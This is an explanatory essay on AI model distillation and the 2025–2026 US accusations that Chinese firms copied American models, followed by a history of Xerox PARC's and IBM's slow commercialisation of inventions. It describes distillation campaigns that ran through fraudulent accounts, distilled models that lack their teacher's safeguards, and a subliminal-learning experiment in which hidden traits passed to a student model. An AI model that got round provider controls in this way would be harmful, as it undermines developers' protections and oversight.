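Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. Since early 2025, American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission.

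### How distillation works

A developer first writes prompts, such as thousands of programming problems of the kind it wants the student model to solve. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers. Then it filters the answers, perhaps by running each program and throwing away those that fail. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting the weights to make the student more likely to answer as the teacher did.

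Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it in training many times.

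The teacher can also score the student's attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This lets the student learn from its own attempts as well as from the teacher's answers.

The original form of distillation used more than the finished answer. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described it in 2015 for models that sort things into categories, but it works for language models too. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score, z_i, and turns the scores into probabilities:

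p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". At a temperature of 1, the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give 69, 21 and 10 per cent, so the student can learn more from the teacher's second and third most likely answers.

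If q_i is the student's probability for the same token at the same temperature, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as a loss:

L_soft = − Σ_i p_i × log q_i

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues combined it with an ordinary loss for the correct answer, L_hard = − log q_correct, calculated at a temperature of 1:

L = a × T² × L_soft + (1 − a) × L_hard

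Here *a* sets how much weight the teacher gets, and T² stops its influence from fading at high temperatures.

In one experiment, a small network trained in the usual way to read handwritten digits made 146 errors on 10,000 test images. Distillation cut this to 74, close to the large teacher's 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

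A rival usually can't see all these probabilities, because developers mainly sell text. It can train on the text alone with a simpler loss:

L_text = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

In this formula, *x* is the prompt and y_t is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. If the student gives Canberra a probability of 60 per cent, the loss for that token is 0.51. If training raises the probability to 90 per cent, the loss falls to 0.11. But one answer doesn't show that the teacher also gave Sydney some probability. A rival would have to ask the same question many times to find that out, and pay for every answer.

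### What a student learns

A model trained on another model's answers can easily copy its style without gaining much of its knowledge, which can make the copy look better than it is. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests of factual knowledge showed little or no improvement. A set of answers contains only a small part of a large model's knowledge, and a small model may not have the capacity to store much more.

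Copying works much better when the answers include worked reasoning. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a 30-question American mathematics competition from 8 to 15. A version trained on 1,000 questions picked at random from the same collection scored only 11, so careful selection seems to help, though the test is small.

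The student model in that experiment had already learned a lot of mathematics. The examples seem to have taught it mainly to work through problems at length and check its work, rather than new facts. Another Berkeley team found something similar in 2025. Training on long solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 per cent compared with training on correct ones, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

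DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its January 2025 paper on its R1 model. It trained one model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on R1's answers. On the same mathematics competition, the first scored 47.0 per cent, the second 72.6 per cent and R1 itself 79.8 per cent. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers worked much better than training it by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

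Coding and using software tools probably copy well for similar reasons, and a developer can test much of the result automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found large gains in these skills from fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare its results with the published experiments.

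Safeguards are less likely to carry over. Anthropic says the protections that stop people misusing Claude don't transfer to a distilled model. Some of them are separate programs that check requests, so a student model can't learn them from ordinary answers. The student's developer would have to build its own safeguards.

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's hidden traits, but mainly when both start from the same base model. In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, a model made to like owls produced lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the base models differed, as they would in most copying between companies.

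### The accusations

The dispute began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation on television.

In a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). The same day, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

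Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 1 per cent to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

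In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he did not name specific Chinese models and that he called legitimate distillation a valid part of AI development. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to act against those responsible.

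Anthropic's September report makes larger claims, based on campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained private information.

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
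| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new figure |

The figures cover different periods, so they don't show which company relied on Claude most. They are also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its smaller models, and the Stanford team used 1,000. Even the 150,000 exchanges in the February report could be useful if DeepSeek chose them well.

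The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further than the companies had. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of these six firms' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

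### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also argues that its findings strengthen the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Anthropic's figures come from its own records. It says it traced accounts to particular companies through technical data and that other firms sometimes confirmed its findings, but outsiders can't check this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, which takes the threat seriously, describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

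The agencies may have seen intelligence they can't publish, but parts of their advisory don't fit the dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but that doesn't explain how it could have used GPT-5 by the middle of the year. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems make the detailed lists hard to trust, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

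The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for the article in The Straits Times. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material before using it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise the agents' work.

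These papers show that distilling American models is common in China. They contain much less evidence about how much distillation improved the flagship models, whose developers publish less about their data.

A model's behaviour is weaker evidence. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, which already contained many ChatGPT answers.

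### The replies

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. In September China publicly rejected the accusations and threatened to retaliate if the United States used them to hold back Chinese developers.

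DeepSeek has answered part of the accusation. In 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning when DeepSeek developed R1, so there was less of it to copy. DeepSeek published its reinforcement-learning method, and other teams have since used similar methods to improve models' reasoning without training them on another model's answers.

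Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its design. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in China's progress, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up.

The timing is some evidence that the followers narrowed the gap partly through their own work. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The campaigns that Anthropic has counted all came after January 2025, so they can't explain the narrowing. The chart isn't conclusive, because earlier distillation that nobody counted may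 have contributed.

Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors after downloading millions of pirated books, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright suits in New York.

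American developers' own training on copyrighted works makes it harder for them to argue that nobody should learn from published or purchased material without permission, though it doesn't answer the claim that Chinese companies used fake accounts. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that such training is fair use, partly because it doesn't stop the originals from selling. A company that distils Claude could make a similar argument, but the model it trains may compete with Claude directly.

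American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so using it differs from breaking into a closed service.

The dispute has not turned the industry against distillation itself. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter published in July 2026, asks policymakers not to confuse distillation, a widely used technique, with misappropriation. OpenAI and Google were not among its first 25 signatories but appear in a later version, which does not list Anthropic. The letter also condemns unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, so OpenAI could sign it without dropping its accusation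 against DeepSeek.

### Is distillation a kind of clean room?

Like the clean-room copying of IBM's BIOS, distillation lets a copier build its own version without taking the original code or weights. The copier still needs its own skill and equipment.

The programmers who wrote a clean-room BIOS never saw IBM's code, but in distillation the student model trains directly on the teacher's words and may repeat some of them. The copier also doesn't have to understand how the teacher solved a problem, whereas Phoenix's engineers had to understand the BIOS.

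An AI developer is also in a stronger position than IBM was. IBM couldn't see what Compaq did with a PC after buying it, but the developer receives every request and can refuse to answer. It can also make each customer accept terms of use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have terms that restrict using their models' output to develop competing models.

It is less clear how well these contracts would hold up in court. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an American appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering. But in 2024 a federal judge dismissed a claim by the social network X against a company that had collected its public posts. He held that X was trying to use contract law to create its own version of copyright. A contract also binds only the parties to it, and an American court may struggle to enforce one against a company in China.

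Copyright probably gives developers little protection against this copying. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that material generated entirely by AI can't be copyrighted, and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights the company has in the output. Publishers of human writing have a stronger case. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries written by the publisher Thomson Reuters to train a competing legal search tool, and Ross appealed.

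Whether copying a model through its answers violates trade-secret law may depend on how the copier got them. The federal statute allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with an automated program could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer might argue the same about millions of answers obtained through fake accounts, but it would still have to show that the answers revealed a secret.

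The American government has threatened to act without waiting for the courts. In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the government could impose sanctions and trade restrictions on companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

### Defences and what they cost customers

Developers can check who their customers are and look for accounts that behave unusually. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudulent users often posed as these groups. Honest students and small companies therefore face more checks before they can use the model.

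When distillers are rare, even a very accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of distillers but also flags 1 per cent of honest customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 99 distillers and 999 honest customers.

Flagging a customer by mistake is more serious if the developer secretly gives suspected distillers worse answers. The three agencies recommend altering responses to make them less useful for training, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* says a provider could also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly flagged hospital or software company might rely on those answers without knowing anything was wrong. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside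 evaluators about changes, since otherwise their tests could be misleading. Adding random variation to everyone's answers avoids singling anyone out but can make the model less accurate for all customers.

Developers can also hide the model's full reasoning and show only a summary. This removes some of the steps that seem most useful to a student model, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to see why the model made a mistake.

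The surest defence is not to sell the model widely. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Suppose a developer uses a new model privately for four months before selling access, and a rival then needs three months to collect answers, train a student model on them and release it. The rival will be seven months behind instead of three. But during those four months honest customers can't use the new model, and the developer gives up sales that could have helped pay for its next one.

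### How much time does distillation save?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much time distillation saves. The three agencies say it makes development "significantly shorter" without giving a figure, and Anthropic says only that copying takes a fraction of the time of independent development. A reliable estimate would require comparing two similar companies that differed only in whether they distilled, or finding a company willing to publish what happened when it stopped distilling.

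Events in late 2026 give rough evidence of how much distillation saves. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that better defences against distillation have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5. One source said that the defences were partly responsible and that new American limits on computing power could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot's releases could move from six months apart to a year or more, but that forecast assumes the company loses all its overseas computing power, so it doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

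Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine its skills in post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects defences against distillation to slow post-training and the smaller updates between major models. He expects limits on computing power to do more to delay the next flagship. This fits the experiments, in which a teacher model was most useful to a student model that was already capable.

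One company's defences may also be less effective if customers can buy a similar model elsewhere. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot responded to the tighter controls at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling models from Google and Meta.

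## Inventions the owner was slow to use: Xerox PARC, IBM Research and Google

A company can also lose its lead by waiting. If an inventor takes ten years to start selling an invention, a rival that needs five years to copy it can reach the market first. In the 1970s Xerox and IBM held back technologies that other companies later built large businesses on. Many people accused Google of the same mistake in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT using a network design that Google's researchers had published five years earlier.

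### What PARC built in the 1970s

When PARC opened, most people who used a computer shared it with many others. PARC's Alto gave each researcher their own machine. Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building it in November 1972 and had a prototype running on 1 April 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). They could work this fast because the design was simple, with only 160 chips in the processor. By the end of 1976 Xerox's staff were using about 200 Altos every day.

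The Alto stored each dot on the screen separately in memory, so software could draw pictures and different typefaces instead of choosing from a fixed set of characters. Diana Merry programmed overlapping windows on the Alto in 1973.

Larry Tesler, another PARC researcher, doubted that the mouse was useful and set out to prove that it wasn't. He had people who had never seen a computer edit text with arrow keys for an hour, then showed them the mouse. After a couple of minutes with it, they never went back to the keys.

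Ethernet connected the Altos through a shared cable. A computer waited until the cable was quiet and then sent its message with the recipient's address attached. If two computers sent at once and garbled each other's messages, each waited a random time and tried again.

| Invention | Working at PARC | First Xerox product | Others that built businesses on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with a graphical interface | 1973 | Star workstation, 1981 | Apple, Microsoft |
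| Ethernet | By 1975 | Office system, 1979 | 3Com |
| Laser printer | 1972 | Xerox 9700, 1977 | Canon, Hewlett-Packard |

Xerox took eight years to get from the Alto to the Star. Until 1976 it had no department for turning PARC's prototypes into products, and in August of that year it rejected a proposal to mass-produce the Alto. The Star cost $16,995, and a system for three users, with a network and a printer, cost more than $100,000, according to *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002). IBM's first PC, which came out a few months later, could do much less, but it started at $1,565, a price a small office could afford.

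The delay also slowed PARC's research. Alan Kay, who led the group behind the windows, had wanted to throw the Altos away after three years and build machines ten times faster. There was no money for that in 1976, and researchers spent their time trying to get their old work to market. The faster machine arrived only in 1979. Kay and Tesler left the next year, Tesler for Apple.

### Apple's visits in 1979

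In a famous story, Steve Jobs of Apple saw the graphical interface at PARC in December 1979, realised what Xerox had missed, and set out to copy it. IEEE Spectrum's article repeats part of the story, saying that Apple conceived its Lisa computer after the visit.

Apple had already started both the Lisa and the Macintosh before it visited Xerox PARC, according to Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit*. Apple documents from the autumn of 1979 describe a Macintosh with graphics, several typefaces and a pointing device. PARC's Alto computer was also no secret, since about 2,000 visitors saw it in 1975 alone.

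Accounts differ on how far the Lisa had got. According to the Stanford account, it was moving towards an Alto-style screen under pressure from two Apple engineers, Bill Atkinson and Jef Raskin. Raskin, who started the Macintosh project, remembered the Lisa having a green screen that could show only fixed characters. In Stanford University's *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh*, he says he arranged for Jobs to see PARC because Jobs kept trying to cancel the Macintosh, and he hoped Jobs would stop once he understood the project.

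Apple's staff went to PARC twice. Jobs and his engineers wanted to see more than visitors usually saw, including the workings of Smalltalk, the programming system that ran the windows. Adele Goldberg, one of its developers, refused because she suspected Apple would take the technology, but Xerox's management overruled her, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. In an interview quoted in omar.website's *three things*, Jobs said he was so dazzled by the graphical interface that he hardly noticed the network of more than 100 Alto computers.

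Xerox let Apple into PARC because it wanted to invest in the company before it went public. It bought 100,000 shares for $1 million, according to a Malcolm Gladwell article summarised in MacDailyNews' *Creation myth* (2011). *What Really Happened* (Heath R., 2020), a museum guide's blog post without sources, puts the price at $10.50 a share and says Xerox soon sold all its shares for about $1.2 million. If so, Xerox made about $150,000 and missed a much bigger gain when Apple went public in December 1980.

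Apple took no code from PARC and had to do a great deal of work itself. *On Xerox, Apple, and Progress*, by Bruce Horn, who worked at both places, describes some of this work. Smalltalk couldn't redraw a partly hidden window until the user clicked on it. Apple's Bill Atkinson didn't know this, and he worked out how to redraw such windows without a click. Apple's engineers also invented pull-down menus and a way to move files by dragging them.

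Apple's text editing, including cut and paste, was identical to what Tesler had developed at PARC. Raskin suggested that Apple had developed it independently, but Horn replies in *Bruce Horn Response* that PARC's version was older than Apple. Raskin also said that Apple took people, ideas and even typeface names from the Xerox Star for the Lisa.

The demonstration probably helped most by proving to Jobs and Apple's engineers that the interface worked. Staff whom Apple hired, such as Tesler, could supply far more detail than two short visits. Xerox later sued Apple over the interface and lost, according to a column on ArcaMax.

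Apple also had to make the technology cheap. The Lisa, released in 1983, cost almost $10,000 and failed largely because it was expensive and slow. The Macintosh, released a year later, cost $2,495. Xerox's managers may therefore have been right that few customers would pay for an Alto in 1976, though they could have worked on making it cheaper.

### The invention that paid for PARC

Gary Starkweather had the idea for the laser printer in 1967, while working for Xerox in Rochester, New York. A copier forms an image of a page on a light-sensitive drum, which transfers it to paper. Starkweather wanted a computer to draw the image on the drum with a laser.

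Starkweather's colleagues weren't keen on his laser printer because it didn't look like a copier. In *Birth of the laser print*, Starkweather (1997) recalls another objection, which was that Xerox had invested in 700 units of an older printer that the laser would make obsolete. He escaped these objections by moving to PARC.

A spinning mirror with many sides swept the laser beam across the drum. Tiny errors in the angle of each side made the printed lines wobble, and a sufficiently accurate mirror cost about $10,000. Starkweather found, to his great surprise, that a lens that cost about $5 could steer the stray beams back into place.

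Xerox was still slow to sell the printer. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory invited bids for five laser printers. According to IEEE Spectrum, a Xerox executive blocked a bid because the company might lose $150,000 if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Two years later a committee was about to choose a different technology when Jack Goldman, the head of research, flew two executives to California overnight to see the laser printer working. Goldman then wanted to build it on an existing copier, but Xerox insisted on waiting for a new model.

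The result was the Xerox 9700, which Thompson's *Development of the First Laser Printer* dates to July 1977. Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* reports that IBM had already brought out a laser printer. The 9700 was still a great success. IEEE Spectrum reports that profits from laser printing more than repaid everything Xerox had spent on PARC in its first ten years. One account in DigiBarn's *Personal Recollections of the Xerox 9700 Electronic Printing System* puts the income at $1 billion a year, but gives no source.

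Xerox had an advantage here. It could use the drums and ink powder from its copiers, while IBM had to develop its own, as Starkweather explained in an interview on the same site. Xerox also had experience already in selling large, fast machines to companies that printed a lot of pages.

Xerox did much less well with small printers. Hewlett-Packard sold more than 250,000 of its LaserJets in the first year, and Canon made the laser mechanism for later models from Hewlett-Packard and Apple. Xerox had lost the market for small copiers in much the same way.

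### Why Xerox liked fast machines

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom explain this pattern through Xerox's business model, meaning how it found customers, charged them and made a profit. In the late 1950s Xerox, then a small company called Haloid, tried to interest IBM, Kodak and General Electric in its 914 copier, but all three turned it down. IBM's consultants thought the machine had no future in offices because nobody would pay thousands of dollars to make a few copies a day.

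Haloid leased it out instead. A customer paid $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and four cents for each extra copy. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day, or 40,000 in a month of 20 working days, so the monthly bill was $95 plus 38,000 × $0.04, or $1,615. The machine cost about $2,000 to make, so at that rate it paid for itself in less than two months, apart from the cost of service.

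Xerox therefore had every reason to build faster copiers. David Kearns, a later chief executive, wrote that a slow copier meant "money plucked out of our pocket". This incentive helps explain why Xerox left small offices to Canon and Ricoh, a choice that the 1975 antitrust decree cannot explain.

The 9700 fitted this business model well, because it printed two pages a second and customers kept it busy. Personal computers and networks didn't print anything by themselves. Xerox tried to sell the Star the way it sold copiers, through its own salespeople and as a complete system that worked only with other Xerox equipment.

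### The companies that left

Between 1979 and 1998, 35 companies left Xerox with technology from its laboratories. *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2011) describes how Xerox at first left these companies alone, then ran its own venture fund, and finally kept only those that suited its strategy. Some also raised money from outside investors.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compare six of the 35.

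Robert Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet with David Boggs, left Xerox in 1979 to found 3Com. Xerox licensed its four Ethernet patents to him for only $1,000 because it wanted its printers to work with computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, and a common standard would help. Like AT&T with the transistor, Xerox was giving away something that would make its main product more useful. 3Com later sold Ethernet cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers, a business Xerox had shown no interest in.

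John Warnock and Charles Geschke had worked on software that told printers how to draw a page. They spent more than a year trying to persuade Xerox to make it an open standard, but the head of the printing division couldn't see how Xerox would profit. They left and founded Adobe. At first they planned to sell a complete publishing system, much as Xerox would have done. Jobs asked them to license him just the software. They refused, but he asked again, and licensing the software became their business.

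SynOptics also changed its plans, moving from fibre-optic networks to running Ethernet over copper wires that IBM had already installed in customers' offices, and it succeeded. By contrast, Metaphor sold complete systems through its own sales force, and IBM eventually bought it for less than its investors had put in. LiveWorks made electronic whiteboards, lost tens of millions of dollars and closed in 1997.

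The sixth company, Documentum, shows that a spin-off could succeed while keeping some of Xerox's practices. It sold document software partly through Xerox's salespeople, but designed the software to work with equipment that customers already owned. When Documentum went public in 1996, Xerox held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and Documentum was worth $323 million at the end of the first day of trading.

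3Com and Adobe were two of the 35 spin-offs from research that Xerox had paid for. On 20 June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at about $13 billion. Together the two spin-offs were worth almost two and a half times as much as Xerox.

The comparison exaggerates what Xerox lost. Most of 3Com's value probably came from the majority stake it still held in Palm, a handheld computer maker that had nothing to do with PARC. Technology shares were also very expensive in 2000, while Xerox was in financial trouble. Above all, Adobe might never have been worth $15 billion inside Xerox, as Chesbrough and Rosenbloom acknowledge. Other printer makers might not have adopted a standard that a competitor controlled.

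Their explanation has a weakness too. They chose six cases to illustrate different approaches, and they judged the business models after they knew which companies had succeeded, so they could blame any failure on the wrong model.

Chesbrough's *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* offers some broader evidence. Spin-offs with more venture capitalists on their boards did better, and those with a chief executive from inside Xerox did worse. This fits the idea that Xerox's habits held the spin-offs back. But venture capitalists try to pick the most promising companies, so their advice may explain only part of the better performance.

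### Two cases from IBM Research

IBM had a different problem from Xerox, because the inventions its researchers produced in the 1970s were in its main business.

In 1970 Edgar Codd of IBM's San Jose laboratory published a paper proposing that large databases store everything in tables. Users would say what information they needed, and the software would work out how to find it. IBM's existing system, IMS, stored records in a tree. If the tree listed each supplier with its parts underneath, a program that needed to find every supplier of a certain bolt had to search the whole tree.

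IBM researchers spent much of the 1970s building a prototype called System R, along with the query language that became SQL. Larry Ellison and two colleagues read their published results, founded the company that became Oracle in 1977, and sold their first relational database in 1979. IBM's first SQL product came out in 1981, 11 years after Codd's paper.

IBM had good reason to protect IMS, a recently launched product that many large customers relied on. Codd's idea also needed years of work. Early relational databases were slow, and System R's researchers had to show that software could choose an efficient way to answer a question.

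Despite Oracle's two-year lead, IBM built a very large business on DB2, which it launched for its mainframes in 1983. Oracle did well on smaller computers that DB2 didn't run on. The published papers helped create a strong competitor, but IBM kept most of its customers.

IBM took longer to profit from a new kind of processor. In the mid-1970s John Cocke and his colleagues noticed that programs rarely used a computer's more complicated instructions. They designed a processor, the 801, that had only simple instructions and could carry them out very quickly. Other researchers later named this approach RISC, for reduced instruction set computer.

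The time a program takes is the number of instructions, multiplied by the clock cycles each one needs, multiplied by the length of a cycle. Suppose a conventional processor needs 100 instructions at six cycles each, or 600 cycles. A RISC processor might need 130 instructions, because each does less, but only 1.5 cycles for each. That is 195 cycles, so with the same clock it finishes in about a third of the time. (These figures are made up.)

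IBM had a working 801 by about 1980 but didn't sell a RISC workstation until 1986, and that machine was slow and sold poorly. By 1987 Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun had RISC products of their own. Joel Birnbaum, who had overseen the 801's researchers at IBM, led Hewlett-Packard's effort, and MIPS grew out of independent research at Stanford. IBM first had a successful RISC range in 1990.

The 801 couldn't run the software that IBM's customers had written for System/360 and its successors. Compatibility among those machines had protected IBM from competitors for years, so it was hard to persuade the company to adopt a faster processor that lacked it.

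### Which explanation fits?

The best-known explanation for such delays is Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the new product replaces profit the monopolist already earns. But its size depends on what rivals are about to do.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from an old product. A new product would bring in 60 a year in total, take away 50 of the old profit whoever sells it, and cost each seller 20 a year. If a rival launches as well, the two share the 60 equally. The company's profit is then:

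| | Rival stays out | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 100 | 50 |
| Company launches | 90 | 60 |

A company that expects no competition does better by waiting to launch. Once it expects a rival to launch, it should launch too, because it will lose its old profit anyway.

The economist Mitsuru Igami studied the disk-drive industry and estimated in 2017 that established companies' fear of replacing their own products explained at least 57 per cent of the gap between them and newcomers in adopting a new size of drive. The estimate depends on his model of the industry, but it suggests that the effect can be large.

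IBM's databases fit this explanation fairly well, but the laser printer fits it only partly. People at Xerox objected that it would replace the older printers, but Starkweather recalled that customers kept those machines after the laser printer came out, so the company had overestimated what it would lose. The replacement effect can't explain why Xerox rejected the Alto, because the company had closed its mainframe computer business in 1975 and had hardly any computer profits to protect.

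Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark proposed another explanation in 1990. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. A company organises its departments around the existing design, so it can overlook a new arrangement of familiar parts, which they called *architectural innovation*. Their main evidence came from machines for making computer chips. Engineers at Kasper, a leading manufacturer, examined a new Canon machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own because they missed the changes that made it better.

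Henderson and Clark also mention Xerox, which took almost eight years to produce a good competitor to small Japanese copiers, even though it had invented the basic technology. Their theory explains that delay well. It is less useful for the Alto, because PARC's researchers fully understood how its parts fitted together, and the difficulty was in selling it.

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), is about customers. A newcomer starts with a product that is worse by the usual standards but cheaper or more convenient. The established company's best customers don't want it, so the company sensibly ignores it. The product then improves until those customers switch.

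Small copiers and the early PC both fit Christensen's account of leading firms ignoring cheap, inferior products. RISC workstations don't, because they were faster than the competition from the start and were bought by demanding engineers. The Alto doesn't fit either, because it was more advanced than anything on sale when Xerox turned it down.

Other researchers have questioned how often disruption happens. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven clearly fitted all the main parts of the theory. The historian Jill Lepore pointed out that Seagate, one of the established companies in Christensen's study of disk drives, was still thriving decades later.

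Managers can also be wrong, as when Xerox refused to risk $150,000 on five laser printers. They can be distracted too, and strategy+business suggests that Xerox's leaders were too occupied with Japanese copiers to pay attention to personal computers. But bad decisions are easy to find in hindsight. Nobody blames Xerox for failing to sell the combined scanner and fax machine that PARC also spent years on, which would have needed tens of thousands of chips.

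I have found no better explanation for Xerox than Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's. The same managers dealt with the laser printer and the Alto, but the printer, which made money from printed pages, got to market first and earned billions. At IBM, the need to keep old customers' software running seems to have mattered more.

### Google and the transformer

Google soon used the transformer in search, but it was much slower to offer the public a chatbot. A year after the 2017 paper, Google researchers published BERT, a transformer that interprets text, and by late 2019 the company was using it for about one in ten American searches in English.

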